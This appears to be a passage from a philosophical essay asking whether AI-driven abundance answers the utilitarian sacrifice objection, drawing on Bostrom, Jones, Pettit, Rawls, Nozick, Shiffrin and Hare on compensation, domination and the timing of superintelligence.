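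People do protect others who have little leverage. Shulman and Bostrom note that societies preserve and support minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. So it would be too cynical to assume that Ruth's income will end as soon as nobody needs her. Still, many people who pay for the elderly have old parents and expect to grow old themselves. The owners of AI may have no similar reason to identify with people who live on payments.

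With abundance, Omar would save very little by breaking his promise to pay Ruth, but she would have no leverage to make him regret it. Whether he kept paying would then depend on quite small differences in what he cares about. He would continue if he wished her well even slightly. He might stop if he mildly disliked her, or if he had a rival who spent every available dollar on more computing power. Drago and Laine concede that abundance could cushion people against a great deal of inequality and turmoil, but add that neither competition nor greed has a natural stopping point. International tensions have risen lately even though the world is richer than it has ever been.

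A maximizer would be an especially unreliable payer because it would stop paying as soon as it found a better use for the money and could safely cancel the payments.

Low risks also add up over long periods. With a 0.1% chance of cancellation each year, someone who lived for a thousand years would have only about a 37% chance of being paid throughout. After proposing that humans keep 0.01% of resources, Shulman and Bostrom write that the greater challenge is to find an arrangement that "stably avoids one party trampling the other" later. Digital minds might outnumber humans and think much faster, so humans could not count on enforcing the deal.

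Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the arrangement going and will design their successors to want the same. This could make Ruth's share very secure. But many people would object if parents edited their children's genes to make them obedient, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether engineering digital minds to approve of human privileges would be wrong for the same reason. They don't fully resolve this. If it is wrong, humans could be secure only by controlling digital minds in a way they would not accept for their own children.

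### Being at someone else's mercy

So far, power has mattered because it protects future welfare, and a utilitarian can fully accept that. She would count a 5% risk to Ruth's income as a loss, and she might favor elections, courts and widespread ownership because they reduce such risks. Bostrom and colleagues add that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Both options give a person control over one life on average, so if people's preferences reflect their welfare, spreading power widely can raise total welfare.

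Some philosophers make a second claim, that it is wrong in itself for one person to be at another's mercy. Suppose Omar pays Ruth's income and is so kind that there is no chance he will cancel it, so her welfare is safe. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does, and he called this domination. A slave with a gentle master may do as he pleases, but only while his master's goodwill lasts. On this view, Ruth would be freer with a smaller income that she received by right.

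Elizabeth Anderson reached a related conclusion in her 1999 essay *What Is the Point of Equality?* She argued that egalitarians had focused too much on how to distribute goods, when their main aim should be a society in which people relate to one another as equals and nobody can oppress anyone else. Anderson could accept that Omar is a thousand times richer than Ruth, provided that his money didn't buy him power over her and that Ruth could take part in public life as an equal. Anderson would have to object if everyone were rich but most people were subject to the will of a few.

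Some critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue roughly that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will certainly never interfere takes away little or no freedom. Another objection is that a large enough group of citizens could always band together against Ruth, so nobody can be completely free of other people's power. Pettit can answer that laws and elections give Ruth some control over what her fellow citizens do to her, while she has no such control over Omar. That seems a real difference, though it is one of degree.

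Domination is a separate complaint from the three that critics usually mean by "sacrifice". Ruth could be better off than before AI, have a fair share of the wealth, and never have served as a means to anyone's ends, yet still depend on Omar's permission for everything she has. If Pettit and Anderson are right, giving her more money doesn't answer this complaint.

A utilitarian can partly agree with them. If Ruth feels humiliated or anxious, that lowers her welfare. If welfare includes more than pleasant experience, independence could be part of it, and losing it would count even if Ruth never noticed. But a utilitarian has to add this loss to everyone else's gains and losses, and so can't say that Omar's power wrongs Ruth in a way that larger gains to others couldn't justify.

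Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group that wants to end democracy and steer society toward a better future. The group's plan has a 20% chance of success, and if it succeeds, society achieves 50% of the greatest possible value. A liberal democracy is certain to achieve 45%. Assuming that failure is worth nothing, the plan is worth 10% on average, so anyone who maximizes expected value should choose democracy. But if powerful AI raised the chance of success to 95%, the plan would be worth 47.5%, and a maximizer who cared only about welfare would have to support it. Pettit could still object that the plan would leave everyone else at the group's mercy.

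## Harms and risks borne before the gains arrive

Someone who loses her livelihood or dies before AI makes the world rich gets nothing back from the people who enjoy the wealth later. If Ruth loses 10 units of welfare in 2030 and a child born in 2050 gains 50, the loss and the gain belong to different lives, so the separateness of persons applies across time as well as between people living at the same time. In 2060, everybody alive could be better off than people were before AI, partly because some of those who lost most have died.

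Rawls cited the Russian writer Alexander Herzen's remark that later generations profit from the work of earlier ones without bearing the same burdens. Rawls thought it natural but mistaken to call this unfair, because later generations can't send anything back to earlier ones. In his view, justice concerns how a society responds to that fact.

Governments can borrow to compensate people harmed before the gains from AI arrive, as long as those people are alive to receive the money. Suppose AI costs ten million American workers $30,000 a year each for ten years. Replacing their lost pay would cost $3 trillion, roughly a tenth of what the US economy now produces in a year. If the economy then grew tenfold, the debt would be about a hundredth of a year's output, ignoring interest. Lenders who expected such growth would probably demand high interest, but later wealth could still pay for much of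 the earlier loss.

### Lost livelihoods

The best-known precedent is the Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages then began to rise along with productivity. By that time, people who had started work at 15 in 1800 were 55 or had died.

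Allen argues that new technology required heavy investment, which high profits paid for. If he is right, the case is more troubling, because the workers of 1820 missed a later prosperity that their low wages helped to finance. Other historians dispute the length of the pause in wage growth, and Gregory Clark's figures for building workers show wages rising sooner. But even if average wages rose, some trades did badly, as hand-loom weavers did once factories had power looms.

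Losing a job can also do lasting damage to people who find another one. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), studied Pennsylvania workers who had held their jobs for years and then left firms that were shrinking sharply. Their long-run earnings were about 25% a year lower than they would otherwise have been, and the losses were large even for those who found work at similar firms. If Ruth had been earning $60,000, a 25% loss would cost her $300,000 over twenty years. Many of the workers lost their jobs in the early 1980s, during a deep recession in a state with declining heavy industry, so losses may be smaller in better times.

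It is hard to tell how many jobs AI has eliminated so far. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or keep quiet about cuts that AI caused. Layoff counts also leave out people whom firms would have hired if not for AI. AI creates jobs too, such as building data centers, though many of those construction jobs will end when the centers are finished.

Even if AI created more jobs than it destroyed, some people could still lose out. A graphic designer who loses her job to AI is unlikely to become an electrician on a building site.

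### Gains before and after the outcome is known

When harms are uncertain in advance, everyone can have reason to accept a risk that will hurt some of them. Suppose the rest of Ruth's life will contain 20 units of welfare. A new technology would double that to 40, but it has a 1% chance of killing her at once. Her expected welfare rises from 20 to 39.6, so the gamble is good for her.

If all 8 billion people are in the same position, the technology raises everyone's expected welfare. Philosophers call this an *ex ante* Pareto improvement, meaning a Pareto improvement judged before the outcome is known. An *ex post* Pareto improvement is one judged after the outcome is known.

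A change can easily be a good bet for each person and still leave some people worse off. Suppose a technology is a good bet for each of 8 billion people despite giving each a 1% risk of death. If the risks are independent, as with a rare side effect of a drug, about 80 million people will die, so some people are practically certain to end up worse off. If everyone shares a single risk, as they might with an AI system that either works or kills everyone, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that all 8 billion do.

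The expected number of deaths is 80 million in both cases, so a maximizer that counted only people now alive would rank them equally. The sacrifice objection applies more clearly to independent risks, because 80 million people die while the rest enjoy the gains. With the shared risk, nobody gains while someone else loses. The parent in Otsuka's example relied on the same difference when choosing the suburb for a single child with uncertain prospects but not for two children with conflicting needs.

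Yet many people would find the shared risk much worse, because it could end humanity. The separateness of persons cannot explain that judgment. They may care about future generations, or about things they hope will outlast them. A total utilitarian agrees that the shared risk is worse, since extinction would also prevent all the good lives that could have followed.

Whether everyone can expect to gain also depends on what people know. Suppose the technology kills only people with a certain gene, which 1% of the population has. As long as nobody can test for the gene, everyone's expected welfare goes up. Once a cheap test exists, 80 million people can learn that the technology will kill them, so they no longer expect to gain from it. It would be strange if refusing to run the test could make the technology fairer. The harms from AI are also partly predictable, since a translator already has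 more reason to fear for her job than a plumber does.

### How much risk more wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, a society can run advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year adds about 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the tradeoff.

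The society should stop when another year of growth is no longer worth another year of risk. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, *g* the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk. Running AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*,

or, in other words, as long as *v* is less than *g*/*δ*, which is 10 in this case. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is typically valued at about $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000.

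As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and each extra dollar matters less to them. With logarithmic utility the rise is slow, and *v* reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. The result is very sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below the starting *v* of 6, so the society should never start.

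If welfare levels off, so that *x*-fold growth adds 1 − 1/*x*, the society is far more cautious and stops after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk is 4%. On this assumption, a year of average American life is worth 6 units today, and infinite wealth would raise that only to 7. If incomes would otherwise stay the same, no one should therefore accept more than a one-in-seven risk for infinite wealth. Jones's limit is about 7%, half as much, because ordinary growth would in time provide much of the same benefit.

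The abundance argument is strongest if extra wealth soon stops adding much to welfare, because very rich people then lose little by sharing. But that would also make the prospect of great wealth a poor reason to risk anyone's life.

Longer lives are a much stronger reason to accept the risk. If AI also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise from about 7% to about 30%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the gain does not shrink as people get richer. In another of his examples, which gives every future year equal weight, a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50% to double everyone's lifespan.

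These calculations use an average person, but the risk worth accepting depends on how much someone already consumes. On the curve that levels off, and again leaving ordinary growth aside, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a risk of up to 29% in exchange for infinite wealth, while someone with twice the average should accept only up to 7%. At a risk of 10%, the first person gains in expectation and the second loses, so the gamble isn't a Pareto improvement even when judged before the outcome is known.

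The curve also implies, absurdly, that life has zero value for anyone who consumes about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average. Billions of people live on less, and most of them would surely disagree. The model is therefore little help in deciding what risks the world's poor should accept, although they would share any risk of extinction.

### People who would die waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats longer life as the main reason to take the risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building such an AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

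His simplest model compares building it now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the AI kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

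A society can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's second model, people keep dying at the usual rate during the wait, and the danger falls by a fixed percentage each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delays that maximize life expectancy:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay |
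| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if safety research is neither very fast nor useless. If it is fast, the danger is soon small enough to launch, and if it achieves nothing, people die during the wait and the launch is no safer. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, about a fifth of people now alive would die during the wait, and the rest would face a 19% chance that the launch killed them.

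Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions. People may care less about distant years, find life after AI twice as good, or value a tenth century of life less than a first. With all three assumptions, the best delay in the same case is 8.4 years. When research achieves nothing, the best choice changes from accepting an 80% risk to never launching.

He also expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. So he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He warns that badly designed pauses could backfire, for example by pushing the work into secret military programs.

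No single launch date is best for everyone, so any date society chooses leaves some people worse off than they could have been, for the sake of others. Suppose again that the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's formula implies that a person who expects to live 10 more years should want to wait about four months, while a person who expects to live 60 more should want to wait nearly 13 years. If society launches after four months, the younger person faces a risk of almost 50% that she had good reason to avoid. If it waits 13 years, the older person will probably be dead.

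Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worse off would favor an earlier launch, because sick and poor people have less to lose and often can't wait. He also says the conflict would be smaller if weaker and safer AI produced effective treatments for aging, because most people could then survive a long delay while society spent decades making the more powerful systems safe.

A maximizer counts a death caused by delaying AI and a death caused by AI as equally bad if each takes away the same number of good years. Many people would say that a company that kills someone with its technology wrongs that person in a way that nobody wrongs a patient who dies before a cure is found. That difference seems real, but delay still does harm. A government that bans work on a cure actively prevents help, and patients who will die because of the ban can reasonably ask the government to justify it.

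### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In a footnote to his simple model, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of people who die, rather than the chance that everyone does. Killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then slightly raise average life expectancy, from 40 years to 42. This is a clear case of the sacrifice that critics of utilitarianism object to, and it shows why life expectancy alone can't decide the question. The model measures only life expectancy, and Bostrom stresses that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

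In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom's paper for considering only people who exist today and little besides their well-being. He argues that people also care about future generations and that most would be appalled at risking everyone's life for a chance to live to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

Critics made similar points in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Another objected that the surgery comparison seems to ignore the patient's preferences, and that a utilitarian planner decides when to operate. Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the tradeoffs and still make the final decision. He also said he would not defend the focus on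 existing people as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view.

Bostrom's defense is reasonable up to a point, and one participant supported it by arguing that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. But launching a superintelligence differs importantly from surgery because nobody can opt out of a risk that falls on the whole world. A patient who wants to wait can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it.

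Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That would be far more legitimate than a decision by a few companies, but it isn't the same as each person's consent. If 70% of people vote to accept the risk, the other 30% face it too, and the vote alone gives them nothing in return.

### A share for everyone at risk

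Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had earlier argued that people exposed to the risk should get something in return. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the danger from superintelligence, so they argue that fairness requires her to receive a fitting share of the benefits if all goes well. They generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, whether or not the harm occurs. This matters most when nobody could compensate them after the harm, for example because they would be dead.

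Jones reports that Americans' choices imply a value of about $10 million for a 40-year-old's life. At that rate, compensating people for a 1% risk of death would take roughly $100,000 each, or $800 trillion for 8 billion people. That is about ten times what the world produced in 2017, so no developer could pay it in advance. But it would be about 13% of one year's output in the future that Bostrom and colleagues describe, where the world economy has reached $6,000 trillion.

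If everyone shares a single risk and the launch succeeds, everyone it endangered is still alive to benefit from the abundance, which often isn't true in other cases. If the risks are independent, 80 million people die, and at most their heirs can benefit.

It would be a bad idea, though, to base the payments on how much money people would accept to bear the risk. Poor people accept less for the same danger because they need the money more, so it would cost less to endanger the girl in Azerbaijan than an American. Equal payments would avoid this. Bostrom and colleagues warn that the principle could also discourage useful experiments, because innovators who had to pay for every risk they created but couldn't charge for all the benefits might do too few.

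Drivers put strangers at risk without asking their permission, so it isn't obvious that imposing a risk violates anyone's rights. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that people nevertheless have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, but that this right can give way when enough good is at stake. The greater the burden a risk places on someone, the more good it takes to justify imposing it. The burden is the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing 10 units counts the same as a certain loss of one unit.

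In McCarthy's example, a man drives through the country every Sunday for fun, and each trip has a one in a million chance of killing somebody whose house is beside his route. That seems permissible. If the chance were 1%, no one would let him drive for fun. McCarthy thinks some risks are so high that, in normal circumstances, no amount of good can justify imposing them. A maximizer can't agree, because a large enough gain would always outweigh the risk.

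Someone who permissibly overrides another person's right often seems to owe that person something afterwards. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford, 2025) adapts a case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg in which a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks a window to shelter in a stranger's cabin. She does nothing wrong, but most people think she should pay for the window.

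Spafford doubts that the duty to pay always falls on the person who caused the harm. Suppose a computer glitch sends Omar an email, apparently from Ruth, permitting him to do something that turns out to be costly for her. He has no reason to doubt the email and acts on it. It seems unfair to make him bear the whole cost when he took all the care anyone could ask. If so, a careful AI developer might not have to pay alone for harms nobody could have foreseen. Ruth could still have a claim on the public, though. So could people harmed by AI, and a tax on everyone who gained from it would be a sensible way to compensate them.

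### Broken arms and gold bricks

Suppose Ruth survives. She loses her job in 2030, has ten miserable years, and in 2040 becomes far richer than she ever was. Over her whole life she is better off. Rawls's objection doesn't apply to her, because he accepts that a person may trade a loss now for a greater gain later. But someone else made this trade for Ruth.

Shiffrin (1999), in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, presents a case that tests whether a later gain removes the complaint about an earlier harm. A rich man wants to give away some of his wealth and can do so only by dropping gold bricks from a balloon. One brick breaks the arm of a man on the ground, who would not otherwise have received the gold. The injured man may be glad, on balance, to have the gold, but Shiffrin thinks he can still demand damages for his arm.

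Shiffrin contrasts the donor with a rescuer who breaks a drowning man's arm while pulling him out of the water. The drowning man has no such claim, because the rescuer caused a small harm to prevent a greater one. The donor caused a harm only to provide what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, one that doesn't consist in escaping harm. Similarly, it seems permissible to burn an unconscious person's arm to save her face from a fire, but not to make her face stunningly beautiful.

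If Shiffrin is right, the case for imposing harm depends largely on what AI gives people. A cure for Ruth's cancer would save her from harm, like the drowning man's rescue. A tenfold rise in an already comfortable income is more like the gold. Jones's figures similarly justify large risks for longer life but only small ones for greater wealth. But the rescuer breaks the arm of the person he saves. When Ruth loses her job to AI and Omar is cured by it, his cure does not help her.

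The gold case is open to several objections. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a handout from a philosophy of law course, points out that a falling gold brick could kill someone. So we may be condemning the donor for recklessness, and the case looks less clear once we set the danger aside. Money and a broken arm may also be too different for anyone to say whether the man is better off overall.

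The most important objection is that consent explains the difference. A drowning man would almost certainly agree to a broken arm in order to be rescued, but we can't be sure that a stranger would agree to one in return for gold. Shiffrin replies that even if both were equally likely to agree, preventing harm would still justify more than providing benefits does. Readers may not share that intuition. If the stranger had said the day before that he would happily accept a broken arm for that much gold, his claim to damages would look much weaker.

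Critics also dispute Shiffrin's account of harm. She holds that a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will, whether or not it leaves the person worse off than before or than they would otherwise have been. Rabenberg (2015) replies in *Harm* that breaking an unconscious person's arm harms him even if the arm is back to normal before he wakes. A parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud goes against the child's will without harming her. Rabenberg also thinks that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers a small harm, which Shiffrin denies.

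These are good objections to the definition, but the gold case can work without it. Someone could compare outcomes in the usual way and still think a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout describes one such view. But if losses merely count for more, say twice as much, a large enough gain always outweighs them. To support Ruth's complaint after she has become ten times richer, the critic has to say that gains of a certain kind don't cancel harms at all, or that it matters whether anyone asked her.

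### Compensation without permission

Nozick thinks it does matter. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he considers a rule that lets anyone cross another person's boundaries, for example by injuring her or taking her property, as long as he fully compensates her afterwards. Ruth would be no worse off than before, so the rule would prevent the losses central to the usual sacrifice objection. Nozick still rejects it as a general rule.

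One of his reasons is that if people may break arms as long as they pay, everyone has to fear being next. Only the injured are compensated, so people who worried but escaped injury receive nothing. Similarly, millions of people may spend years afraid of losing their jobs or their lives to AI, and a scheme that pays only those who lose them would leave that fear uncompensated.

Another reason is that full compensation leaves all the profit with the person who crossed the boundary. Suppose Omar gains 100 units by doing something that costs Ruth 10. If he pays her 10 afterwards, she is back where she started, and he keeps 90. If he had needed her permission first, she could have held out for 30 or 50. A rule that lets him act and pay later takes away her bargaining power, even if he always pays in full.

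Nozick also thinks the rule would let people use one another as means, because it allows Omar to upset Ruth's plans whenever he can afford to. A larger payment would not remove this complaint. But Nozick does not demand prior consent in every case, because it is sometimes impossible or far too costly to find and negotiate with everyone an action might affect. For example, he would permit pollution if its benefits were large enough to cover compensation for the people it harmed. He admits he has not found a precise rule for such cases.

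An AI developer could appeal to this exception, since no company can negotiate with 8 billion people. The appeal is fairly convincing for small, repairable harms, such as a brief loss of income that the developer repays. It is much weaker for a risk of death, because people fear death more than almost anything else and nobody can compensate the dead.

A utilitarian can count people's fear, and can favor asking permission because people usually know their own interests best. But suppose Omar has already counted Ruth's anxiety and resentment, and the total is still higher if he goes ahead without asking. He then has no further utilitarian reason to ask her.

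## Whether facts about wealth can answer an objection to a moral theory

If every premise of the abundance argument is true, a maximizer would sacrifice no one. The argument's conclusion is that the sacrifice objection is therefore moot. "Moot" could mean that the objection is false, that the situation it describes never arises, or that the objection matters less than it used to.

As long as the premises stay true, the situation will never arise. Most people would then have a reason to worry less about it, since voters don't need to settle a dispute about a choice that no government will face.

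Facts about wealth could show that the objection is false only if the critic was making a prediction. Someone who says that a utilitarian government will enslave a minority is wrong if it never does. But Rawls and Nozick were mainly objecting to what utilitarians accept as a good enough reason for imposing a loss on someone. A theory can be mistaken and still give the right answers wherever people use it. For example, Newton's mechanics is accurate enough for building bridges, but the success of those bridges doesn't show that it holds near the speed of light.

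### What a utilitarian would do if sacrifice paid

Critics can therefore reply that utilitarianism still requires us to sacrifice Ruth *if* doing so would produce the greatest total, although abundance may ensure that it never would. Suppose a man tells his wife that he would leave her for anyone richer. He will stay because she is the richest woman in the country, but knowing this would give her little comfort.

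Frey (1984) explains in *Utility and Rights* that the same worry applies to killing. A classical utilitarian objects to killing because it usually causes grief and fear and ends a life that would have contained more happiness. These are good reasons, but they rest on facts that may not hold in every case. For example, if a new and equally happy person replaced the victim, the new person's happiness would make up for what was lost. Replacing someone is difficult today, but it could become easy if people learned to make conscious software, so new technology can remove facts that protect people as well as supply them.

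In section 26 of *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition), Rawls describes how utilitarians answer the charge that their theory might allow slavery. They say that, given the nature of society, the calculations normally come out against slavery (p. 137). He remarks that utilitarianism characteristically "leaves so much to arguments from general facts" (p. 138). The abundance argument is another argument of this kind, since it adds enormous wealth to the facts that are supposed to keep the theory harmless.

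Rawls gives two reasons, on pages 138 and 139, for building protections into a society's first principles. One is that the facts a utilitarian relies on may be uncertain, and people would rather secure their liberties outright than let them depend on speculative calculations. This reason applies strongly to the abundance argument, which has four premises. Even if each premise were 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 66%.

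The other reason would apply even if the facts were certain. Rawls thinks citizens benefit from telling one another publicly that, although the calculations always favor equal liberty, they "do not wish that things had been different." A maximizer could not sincerely say this. Suppose taking 10 units of welfare from Ruth would bring other people 8, so the maximizer leaves her alone. If it would have brought them 8,000, the maximizer could have raised the total by 7,990. The maximizer therefore has a reason to wish that sacrificing Ruth would have benefited others more.

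### Two officials

Suppose two officials, Nina and Leo, run identical offices, and each pays $50,000 a year to a translator who lost her job to AI. The money adds 4 units a year to the translator's welfare, and its best alternative use would add 3 to someone else's. Nina pays because this use of the money adds the most welfare, while Leo pays because he thinks the translator has a claim on the people who gained when she lost her livelihood.

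For ten years the officials act the same way. Then a company creates a digital mind that would get 6 units a year from the same money. Nina stops paying her translator, and Leo doesn't. Nina is as kind as before and follows the same principle. She paid the translator because the money did the most good there, and now it would do more good if it went to the digital mind.

A utilitarian could object that this makes Nina look foolish, because if she stops the payments, other claimants will fear for theirs and people will stop trusting her office. If that harm exceeds 2 units, she ought to keep paying. A sensible utilitarian official would consider this harm, but its size is just another fact that could change. If the digital mind would get 60 units from the money, the harm from lost trust would have to exceed 56 units for her to keep paying.

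Leo's decisions depend on facts too. He would stop paying if he learned that his translator had never lost her job. He might divert a year's payment to save a thousand lives, though he would then think his office owed her an apology and the money. But he doesn't think her claim ends whenever someone else could benefit more from the $50,000.

### Rawls relies on facts as well

Utilitarians can fairly answer that every moral theory depends on facts for its verdicts, and Rawls agrees. He sees no objection to choosing first principles in the light of general facts about economics and psychology, and he rejects the view that they must hold in all possible worlds. He says that view would turn moral philosophy into "the ethics of creation", the reflections of a god deciding which laws of nature to make. So a follower of Rawls can't refute utilitarianism merely by imagining a world in which sacrificing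 people would maximize utility. Rawls claims only that his principles fit our judgments about justice over a wider range of cases.

Even Rawls's defense of his principle that inequalities must benefit the worst off relies partly on facts. On page 136 he considers the objection that the principle could let the rich gain a billion dollars if the poorest gained a penny, but forbid the same gain if the poorest lost a penny. He answers that real societies don't face such choices. Higher incomes presumably cover costs such as training, and gaps tend to shrink as educated people become more plentiful and opportunities widen.

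AI could undermine that answer. If machines do the skilled work, educating more people will not reduce Omar's lead, and a choice between a billion dollars for him and a penny for Ruth becomes easier to imagine. So if changing facts can be used against utilitarians, they can be used against Rawls too.

According to Kofman's *How Insensitive* (2012), Cohen thought Rawls had a double standard. Rawls would not let liberty depend on utilitarian calculations, yet he relied on his own predictions to show that his principles would not permit excessive inequality. Cohen went on to argue that "every fact-sensitive principle reflects a fact-insensitive principle" (quoted in Crooked Timber, *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, 2009).

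Cohen uses the example of keeping promises. Suppose we believe we should keep promises because doing so helps people pursue their projects. That fact supports keeping promises only if we also believe we should help people pursue their projects, and this second belief doesn't depend on any fact about promises. If it depends on some other fact, we can ask why that fact matters, and Cohen thinks that after a few steps we reach a principle that depends on no facts at all.

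For Nina, "keep paying the translator" depends on facts, while "do whatever produces the most welfare" does not. Critics object to the welfare principle, so on Cohen's view no discovery about wealth could answer their objection.

Kofman doubts that this picture explains much. We can turn any principle that depends on facts into one that doesn't by putting the facts into an "if" clause, but we would still have to defend the new principle. He argues that we inevitably defend a principle by showing how well it responds to people's needs and abilities in circumstances we can predict. Kurtulmus (2009) also defends Rawls in *Rawls and Cohen on Facts and Principles*, arguing that facts play a similar role in Rawls's theory and in some defenses of utilitarianism.

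If Kofman is right, the abundance argument could give Nina's principle some support, because treating everyone well in the future we expect counts in a principle's favor. But Leo's principle would treat everyone well in that future too, so the forecast gives us no reason to prefer Nina's.

### Hare on unusual cases

The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave perhaps the best utilitarian reply to examples in which sacrificing someone would produce the best outcome overall. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), he distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles, such as not lying and not killing innocent people, and our upbringing makes us feel terrible if we break them. At the critical level, we work out what would be best for everyone in a particular case. We use critical thinking to choose our everyday principles and to decide what to do when they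 conflict.

Hare thinks humans need the simple principles because we often lack the time and knowledge to calculate, and we tend to "cook" our calculations in our own favor. He compares moral principles to a rule about seat belts. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions, it is rational to wear one every time, even though in a few crashes a belt makes injury more likely, perhaps by trapping the driver in a burning car.

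Critics of utilitarianism often describe a sheriff who can do the most good by hanging an innocent man and who knows that nobody will ever find out. Hare replies that our horror at this is to be expected. Good utilitarian parents would raise their children to feel it, because people who feel that way act better in the situations they actually meet. Our horror is therefore weak evidence of what would be right in such an unusual case. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* (1976), Hare calls it "an illegitimate form of argument" to invent fantastic cases in which utilitarians would have to favor extreme inequality.

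This reply explains why a utilitarian can share most people's moral feelings, and it fits well with the abundance argument. If sacrificing someone never did more good than harm, Hare would want children to learn never to do it. If Nina had grown up that way, she might have kept paying her translator even after the digital mind appeared.

Much of the protection Hare's theory gives people comes from facts about human beings. In the late 1970s he imagined an island where a benevolent elite ran slave plantations for the good of all, and where free but poor people from the next island regularly asked to become slaves. He accepted that it could be right not to abolish slavery there. But he thought such an island very unlikely, because human masters would probably become cruel. He held that slavery is wrong because in practice it increases misery. An AI overseer might never become cruel, and then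 Hare would have one less reason to condemn the system.

Hare says we should weigh cases by how likely they are and by how much good or harm is at stake, so he also can't exclude a case merely because it once sounded fantastic. Nozick's utility monster was only a thought experiment in 1974, but most of the people Caviola and Saad surveyed think it likely that someone will create conscious computers this century. By Hare's test, we should now consider such beings when we choose our principles.

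Rare cases can also outweigh common ones. If a principle does 1 unit of good in each of 95 cases and 20 units of harm in each of the other 5, it does 95 units of good and 100 units of harm in total.

Hare allows critical thinking to use hypothetical cases, "even fantastic ones", and he says everyday principles should change when the environment changes. So his theory would keep a rule against sacrifice only while teaching the rule did more good than harm. He argues for this standard separately. When we make a moral judgment, he says, we must be willing to apply it to every similar case, whoever's place we occupy. He thinks this requires us to give equal weight to everyone's equal interests. If that argument succeeds, it answers Rawls and Nozick directly, regardless of how rich the world is.

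### Caring about each person separately

Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, denies that it ignores the separateness of persons. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, which he wrote with Darius Meissner, describes a woman named Connie who has enough anti-venom to save only one of two poison victims. If she is as indifferent between the victims as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens, she is making a deep moral mistake. Chappell argues that utilitarians can instead value each person's welfare as a distinct good, feel torn between the victims, and regret the death of the one they don't save.

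In another essay, *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that only theories that add up people's interests fully respect their separateness. Amy, his ideal utilitarian, wants each person to flourish. Jim wants only for the worst-off position to be as good as possible. He stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds someone worse off, and he doesn't care whether one person or five are in the worst position. Amy minds five times as much when five people suffer as when one does, because each of them matters to her in their own right.

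Hare makes a related point in Frey's collection, replying to the philosopher J. L. Mackie. A judge who listens to both sides and tries to be fair to them does not treat them as a single person. Hare thinks the same is true of someone who gives equal weight to people's equal preferences.

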